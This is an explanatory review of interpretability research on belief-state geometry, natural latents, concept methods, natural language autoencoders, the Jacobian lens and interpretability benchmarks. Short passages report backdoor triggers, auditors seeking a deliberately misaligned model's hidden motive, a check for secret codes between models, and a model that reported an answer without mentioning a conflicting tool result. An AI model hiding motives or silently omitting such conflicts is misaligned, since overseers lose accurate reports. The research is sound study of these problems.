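For example, a source might have two hidden states and never switch between them. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, and both states are equally likely at the start. If the first symbol is a 1, the observer multiplies each state's probability by its chance of emitting a 1, which gives $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. Dividing both products by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the belief in the first state becomes $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82. The predicted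 chance that the next symbol is also a 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.77.

In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief and $x$ the new symbol, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the results.

A belief contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Suppose an observer of the repeating pattern starts with no idea of the position. After seeing "01", the observer can be sure that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that has only a 1/4 probability of being 0. An observer who kept only the next-digit probabilities would treat the two cases as the same and make worse predictions one step later. Language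 models face the same problem because, although they train on predicting one token at a time, they have to predict the later tokens too.

### A fractal in the residual stream

This reasoning led to a precise prediction about the geometry of a transformer's activations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each symbol moves this point by its own rule, and applying the rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The researchers calculated the fractal from the source alone. They then used linear regression to look for it in the network's 64-dimensional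 residual stream, and found a plane in which the activations formed nearly the same pattern.

The fractal pattern appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when the regression was fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not simply forced the activations into a fractal.

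For Mess3, one can calculate the belief from the next-symbol probabilities, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (0.31). The whole geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, so a search of one layer would have missed it.

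The theory also doesn't require the geometry to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. The finding that trained networks do represent them linearly is empirical, and it matters to anyone who uses linear methods to look for variables.

### The right picture in the wrong directions

The 2024 study showed that the network contains beliefs but not that it uses them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested whether the same trained network uses them. Ordinary regression again recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the directions it found had virtually no effect on the network's predictions.

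Ordinary regression gives each independent direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction with covariance 1 and variance 10 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with covariance 0.0001 and variance 0.000001 gets a weight of 100, even though the activations barely vary along it. In the Mess3 network, a single direction of almost zero variance accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight.

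Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the two weights in the example become about 0.1 and 0.001. Emneby and colleagues chose the constant that made steering work best, and steering then moved the predictions mostly as the theory requires. The steering error was about 110 times smaller than with ordinary regression and close to that of DAS, which learns its directions from interventions. So the network uses beliefs, but the directions that work for steering show a visibly distorted triangle, with a reading error about 40 times larger. The near-perfect fractal therefore came partly from directions that the network does not use.

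### What attention can and cannot compute

The update rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines information from all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer network trained on Mess3 sources instead starts from the initial belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for more distant ones.

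The two-state source shows why this is only an approximation. A single 1 raises the belief in the first state from 0.5 to 0.82, a correction of 0.32. Adding this correction twice for two 1s gives 1.14, which is not a possible probability. The correct value is 0.95. In the Mess3 network, the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the ideal one, and Piotrowski and colleagues could predict its shape by summing the separate corrections. The correct fractal appeared only after the MLP. So the task determines what a network must represent by the end, but its intermediate representations also depend on its architecture.

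### Variables that come in parts

A joint belief about many things can need a huge number of dimensions. Two hidden switches have four joint settings, so a joint belief about them takes three independent numbers. If the observations never link the switches, two numbers are enough, one per switch. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn a joint belief or separate ones. They ran five sources side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so that nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. A joint belief about the sources would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total.

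Accounting for 95% of the variance in the trained network's activations took 11 dimensions, and each source had its own plane, roughly perpendicular to the others. Networks large enough to represent the joint belief also kept the sources separate. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five sources depend on each other, and representing them separately loses information. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

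This result bears on how to divide a network because the theory predicted separate subspaces as well as the information they contain. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended it to sources that react to each other's output. When they replaced the network's belief about one source, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, though this didn't work for every process they tried. They also proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two interacting sources, so such a description is no evidence that the data came from two sources. The division is useful when it requires fewer dimensions, an advantage that can disappear when the data are recorded more coarsely.

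The hidden states may also be the wrong variables. Some sequences need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory or its generalisations can describe them in only a few dimensions. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found that networks trained on such sequences represent the smaller description. A researcher who looked only for probabilities of hidden states would have had no finite list of variables to look for. The networks are not physically quantum, since their activations are ordinary vectors.

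### From toy sources to language

All these experiments used artificial sources that the researchers understood completely. For ordinary language, nobody can write down the source or calculate the correct beliefs. In 2024, Shai and colleagues expected that the full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress it. They did not settle which information the model would keep.

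Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six existing language models strings of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model. These scores somewhat overstate the success, because activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave surprisingly high scores for most types of hidden Markov model.

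Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief, while random beliefs had no such effect. It is still unclear whether the models use the part of the belief that goes beyond the next letter. Their predictions were also far from ideal. Those of Qwen3.5-9B were typically about as accurate as the predictions of a method that uses only the last three to five letters.

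*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea arranged eight unrelated SAE directions in a ring and steered a language model along one of them at a time as it wrote. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours. A smaller transformer trained on this text tracked the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score doesn't depend on having learned the ring.

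The arrangement of the eight states is more informative. Jerpelea averaged the smaller transformer's activations for each state, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one fitted these averages best, but it did not stand out in the control. The directions had no such order to begin with, so a circle like the one for weekdays can apparently arise just from which states tend to follow which.

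In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for belief geometry on ordinary text, without knowing what the hidden states might be. Levinson grouped SAE latents and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If the position in the shape is a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single latent does. Five of 13 candidates passed this test in at least one of two versions. Steering also supported the interpretation for only one of the five. That candidate's corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, though the second-person corner was unreliable. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. So far, it is the only one of these results that concerns variables a language model learned from ordinary text.

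### Variables that two observers must share

Computational mechanics concerns one predictor. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but may explain it with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

Suppose a room is at either 10 or 20 degrees, with equal chances, and 50 thermometers each give a reading with a random error of typically 5 degrees (the standard deviation). Divide the readings into two batches of 25. The temperature meets two conditions:

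- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, the first batch tells you nothing more about the second, because the errors are independent.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the temperature from either batch alone. The average of 25 readings has a typical error of 1 degree, so it falls on the wrong side of 15 less than once in a million times.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The exact average of the first batch is not one, because we can tell from the second batch that the room is at 20 degrees, but not that the first batch averaged, say, 19.7. The temperature would not be a natural latent either if each batch had only one thermometer, because a single reading falls on the wrong side of 15 about 16% of the time.

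Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is a function of any variable that Bob could use to explain the connection between the batches. To see why, let $\Lambda$ be Alice's natural latent, which she can calculate from either batch, and let $B$ be Bob's variable. Given $B$, the two batches are independent, so the two calculations of $\Lambda$ are independent too. But they always agree, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. So $B$ fixes $\Lambda$. Bob may use Fahrenheit, or also keep track of whether a window is open, but his model must contain the temperature. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in their labels.

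No other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first batch as his variable, since knowing it leaves him nothing more to learn about that batch. Alice's variable must still be a function of Bob's, so she must be able to calculate hers from the first batch alone. The same argument applies to the second batch, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

### What approximation leaves

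Real data rarely meets the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far it falls short in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then once we know Bob's variable, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's is

$$H(\Lambda \mid B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

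for two batches.

Their example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about this majority is 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the average uncertainty given the coin's bias is at most about 0.12 bits. The uncertainty comes mainly from coins that are almost fair, for which the majority is nearly random. Translation can therefore fail almost completely in a minority of cases even when the average error is small. The bound also becomes weaker as the number of separate observations grows, which is another reason to group readings into two large batches.

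The theorem has other limits. Many sets of data have no useful natural latent. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data, so the theorem depends on an earlier choice of variables. It covers what a model can express but doesn't show where a network would store it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, but they don't prove it.

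A causal state meets the first condition, because the past and the future are independent given that state, but it often fails the second. For example, someone who watches the two-state source for long enough afterwards will find out which state it was in, but won't be able to tell that an earlier observer was 82% sure of it.

### Do different systems converge?

If the task determines the variables, different systems that learn the same task should end up with the same ones. This holds in the small experiments, where Riechers and colleagues found the same belief geometry in transformers and in two kinds of recurrent network. For large models, Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who found that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which items are close together and which are far apart. Their paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*,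 suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

Later tests weakened this evidence. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to estimate the similarity expected by chance and corrected for it. The trend towards similar overall geometry then largely disappeared, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts. Larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

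Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make the trend disappear when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question. Similarity can also have causes other than a shared model of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Training made these models less alike, and much of the resemblance may therefore come from their shared architecture.

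Even if the distances between pictures were exactly the same in two networks, they would not identify the networks' variables. Rotating the brightness network changes its variables but leaves the distance between any two pictures the same.

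## Whose concepts are found, people's or the system's?

Someone who trains an SAE first finds parts of a network and then looks for words to describe them. One can also start with a concept that people already have, such as "striped", and look for it in the network. This guarantees that the result has a clear name, but the network's categories may differ from people's. Finding the parts first leaves room for concepts that nobody thought of, but someone then has to work out what they mean.

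### Looking for a named concept

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The researcher specifies a concept with a set of examples, so the method works on a finished network that never learned the concept's name. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) asks, for instance, whether the concept "woman" affects how strongly an image classifier predicts "doctor". The steps are:

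1. Collect pictures with and without women, and record the network's activations for them in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction $v$ that leads most directly from one set to the other is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture $x$ that the network labels "doctor", calculate how fast the "doctor" score $f$ rises as the activations $h$ move along $v$:

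$$S(x) = \nabla f(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

4. Average $S$ over these pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against such tools, describes a significance test that compares the result with one for random images.

This measures whether the concept is readable, as a probe does, and also whether the output is sensitive to it. But it can't show that the concept is one of the network's own variables. In the brightness network, where the output is $3h_1 + h_2$, the sensitivity is 3 for left brightness, 1 for right brightness, 1.41 for contrast and 2.83 for total brightness. A researcher who tested any of these four concepts would find that the output is sensitive to it.

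### Building the concepts into the network

In 2020, Koh and colleagues avoided having to search for a network's variables by designing networks around named ones. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that value and see how the predicted species changes.

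The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a variable labelled "wing colour" also carries other information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in a model with only two active concepts. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even.

Suppose a model must predict whether a digit is odd from two concepts, "is it a 3?" and "is it a 4?", and all ten digits are equally common. A model that used only the true answers would be right about every 3 and 4 but would have to guess for the other eight digits, half of which are odd, so its accuracy could not exceed 20% + 40% = 60%. But concept predictions are usually probabilities. The model might give 1, 5, 7 and 9 a 2% chance of being a 3, and 0, 2, 6 and 8 a 0.1% chance. Both probabilities correctly indicate "not a 3",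 but the difference between them reveals whether the digit is odd, so accuracy can rise to 100%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy gained beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which here is 40 percentage points.

Accurate concept predictions therefore don't show that the variables mean what their labels suggest. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a classifier predicts the label "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". This leakage also undermines corrections by users, because replacing a predicted concept value with the true one removes the hidden information and can make the final answer worse.

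One remedy is to round each prediction to yes or no before the model uses it. Designs that represent each concept by a whole vector tend to leak more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Researchers still disagree about whether leakage is always bad. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates leakage about other concepts from leakage about the final answer, and defends some form of leakage. Leakage can help when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the digit example, a model without it would be stuck at 60%. Some designs let the extra information bypass the concepts openly, but then the named variables no longer account for the whole answer.

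### Naming parts afterwards

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes an open-source system in which language models write the labels, and proposes five new ways to score those labels. Researchers usually judge a label by how well it predicts where the latent is active, as they did with the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

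The label depends on which passages the labeller sees. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 words in a collection of text. The 20 strongest activations all come from legal contracts, but contracts account for only 300 of the 1,000. A labeller who sees only the top 20 will write "legal contracts". This label fits all of the top 20 but only 30% of the full 1,000. If the collection contains 50,000 words of contracts, the label also wrongly predicts activity on 99.4% of those words. A good test of a label therefore has to include weak activations, as well as passages that fit the label but leave the latent inactive.

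A label that predicts a unit's activations well may still describe the wrong property. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites a warning from OpenAI's work on labelling GPT-2's neurons that a label's prediction score can't distinguish what a unit responds to from something that merely accompanies it in the test data. A label that describes the accompanying property can fail when the data change. English may also have no word for what the unit responds to. A longer label with a list of exceptions might then predict better, but at some point it stops being a concept that anyone could use.

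### Concepts that people lack

Game-playing systems are a good place to look for such concepts because they can surpass people without learning from them. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond human knowledge of chess. After four top grandmasters were shown positions that illustrated these concepts, all four got better at solving such positions.

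The grandmasters learned from examples, so people can learn something from a concept before it has a name. But four players is a small sample, and finding better moves doesn't show that a player's new idea matches the one in AlphaZero. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because a strong program can check every answer.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. They taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. This shows that new words can help people control a model, but it is weaker evidence about concepts that people lack, since people already understand length and variety.

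Whether a system's concepts must be expressible in human concepts depends partly on what "expressible" means. People may have no word for a concept but be able to describe it briefly, or they may need to learn it from examples because no short description exists. The work of Schut and colleagues supports the view that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but success with a few can't show how many others people can't learn. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raise the separate possibility that a model may be unable to put some of its own information into words, even if people could understand it. For example, a model with a hidden backdoor might not be able to describe what triggers it, although other techniques can detect the trigger.

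### Translating an activation into English

This possibility matters for their own method, which Anthropic published in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in ordinary English instead of dividing it into parts. It uses two language models that both start from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to recover the activation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

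$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, FVE is 0.7. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to good reconstructions.

This objective does not require an explanation to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from this style. FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end.

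They checked the explanations in several ways:

- **Editing.** When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to mention "mouse", reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".
- **Tracing a fault.** An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.
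- **Rewording.** Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly reduced FVE, so the two models were probably not using a secret code.
- **Auditing.** Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, when they had no access to its training data.

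These results show that the explanations contain useful information, but many individual claims in them are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. Anthropic's researchers advise reading the explanations for recurring themes.

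The same post describes training an NLA for a small Qwen model on deliberately false guesses by Claude. The NLA's final FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA that started from ordinary guesses. Yet only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. (The ordinary one started at 21%, so further training made it less accurate.) One likely reason the FVE scores were so close is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word alone helps the reconstructor a great deal.

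Šekrst and Geld explain that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with a test in which a model chose between accounts of an activation. The model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent accounts containing one to four false claims (chance is 50%). A high FVE is therefore poor evidence for any single claim in an account.

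Bazzani and Mossing (2026) are more optimistic in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or a book's period. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself. The explanations evidently brought out information the model had trouble reporting. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training also made the explanations more accurate. But some scores, including the one for a book's period, fell during long training while reconstruction kept improving.

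### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens also turns activations into words, but it needs only one matrix per layer. Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

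$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which is the average effect of a small change at token $t$ on the last layer's activations at that token and all later tokens $t'$. They averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's usual output matrix gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers.

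Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If a direction makes "orange" more likely in half of all texts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens won't show it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens therefore tends to show directions whose effects are large and consistent, whether or not they account for much of the activations' variance.

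When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the model's "spider" direction for its "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

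To find out whether the lens directions were special, the researchers also obtained a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations. They split it into a sum of up to 25 lens directions, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately in 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Share of answers that changed as intended |
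|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part of the averaged vector made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held fixed | 6% |

The small part that the lens captures therefore largely determines the answers to these questions. The swaps' success is much stronger evidence than a plausible list of words, because the swaps would fail if the directions merely accompanied the reasoning.

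Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, reproduced several results in an open Qwen model. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small informal test, the lens did worse than the logit lens. Later versions address some of the noise: *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the Jacobian is calculated, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add a step that mostly discards groups of activations that give poor readings.

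### What the words leave out

The lens has a direction for every token, but there are more tokens than dimensions, so an activation has no unique description in terms of these directions. A short sum of lens directions never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance. The lens shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together, so it could not be used to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

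Some of what the lens misses affects the model's output. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, and swapping them changed its answer. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Someone who relied on the lens would have missed the character count, one of the best-understood variables in any language model.

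The model's vocabulary of tokens also limits which concepts the lens can show. Nanda and two colleagues found that Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's activations after ambiguous sentences, such as lines that might be prose or poetry. Suppressing the directions for these phrases seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The lens could show these phrases because each is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary. Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar concepts that the lens can't show.

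An NLA can use whole sentences, so it can express relations and concepts that no single token names. But it can't show which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer something the activation doesn't contain, and that its explanations don't reveal the geometry of the activations or the algorithm that uses them. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool that wrongly returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers had to return to a method that divides activations into features. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active before the tool ran and outweighed a feature for the tool's result.

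## Which framing does best on common tests?

Most researchers test their preferred kind of variable on tasks they chose themselves, so one group's success with directions is hard to compare with another's success with neurons or curves. A common test applies several methods to the same system and task. The results are easiest to check when people already know the system's real parts.

### A chip with a known design

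In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form larger units such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers), and these units carry out a program's instructions. Jonas and Kording could record or disable anything they liked, so a lack of data could not explain a failure. Using the standard methods of neuroscience, they found plenty of structure but did not recover the chip's organisation into gates and larger units.

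When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, some turned out to be necessary for only one of the games. These transistors belong to general-purpose units, such as adders, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors seemed to be tuned to brightness, although none of them is there to represent it. Summarising the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns recovered some real signals, such as the chip's clock, but the researchers identified these by comparing them with signals they already knew.

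The measurements were accurate, and disabling a transistor is a real intervention. The methods failed because they described transistors in terms of games and pixels rather than the chip's own variables, such as the bits in a register. A trained network differs from a chip in many ways, but researchers can make the same mistake whenever they ablate a unit and name it after the task the network then performs worse.

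### Transformers with planted circuits

Researchers can also build transformers whose parts they know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights, so researchers know where each of the program's variables is. However, compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, and a method might succeed only because of this. *Tracr* acknowledges that the compiler is limited in realism and in the programs it can express, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model with it.

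*InterpBench* (2024) partly answers the objection with 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to contain a known circuit. During training, the researchers perform interchange interventions and penalise the network whenever the result differs from the program's. They also swap activations outside the intended circuit and penalise any effect on the output, because without this second penalty the networks did not implement the compiled circuits correctly. Each model still has only one simple algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. A method that fails on these easy cases is therefore unlikely to work on a large model, although success on them is weaker evidence that it will work.

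In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another model of this kind to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection separately, which measures each one's effect instead of estimating it, scored below chance at 0.28, possibly because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Measuring connections one at a time can also miss what happens when several change together.

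These tests use predefined units, usually attention heads and MLPs, and check whether a method finds the right ones. To compare ways of choosing directions, researchers have instead made artificial activations from known features.

### Known features, imperfect recovery

Most types of SAE recovered fewer than a tenth of the artificial features that Korznikov and colleagues used, but those features were independent of each other, unlike real concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the data more realistic in *SynthSAEBench*. They used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, made some far more common than others, and let some occur together more often than they would by chance. Many also form trees, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be present only when "dog" is.

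Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and tested each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a latent is usually right when it is active and is active for most occurrences of the feature. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers for each feature reached 0.974, so a linear method could find the information. SAEs that choose their latents one after another reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the features. When the features were packed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but found the features less well.

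Every feature in these data is a direction, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in SAEs and how researchers train them. The SAEs also had only a quarter as many latents as features, which encourages them to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents, but nobody knows the true number.

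Different designs did best in the two synthetic tests. Matryoshka SAEs were best at finding the features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data with trees, but did badly in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. The TopK SAE did best in that second test, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include its original form. The tests also used different measures and different dictionary sizes relative to the number of features. A ranking from synthetic data therefore depends on guesses about what real features are like.

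### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on real language models. One of its two tracks concerns circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests the faithfulness of circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. On the task with two names in GPT-2 Small, a random ranking scored 0.75. A leading method scored 0.03 when it ranked individual connections and 0.27 when it ranked whole components. This favours connections as units, but partly because the benchmark counts every connection that leaves an included component towards the circuit's size.

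The other track is more relevant to the choice of variables. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a named variable, and each method has to find the part of an activation vector that contains it. In two-digit addition, for example, the variable could be the carried one. While the model runs on 17 + 25, which carries a one, the researcher replaces the chosen part of its activations with the same part from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If that part contains the carry and nothing else, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

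The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. "Coordinates" are single entries of the activation vector. For coordinates, principal components and SAE latents, the researchers trained a mask to select the best units for each variable. DAS learns its own directions for the variable.

| Variable and model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
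|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Position of the right answer in a list, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Answer to a science question, Gemma 2 2B | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Carried one, Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

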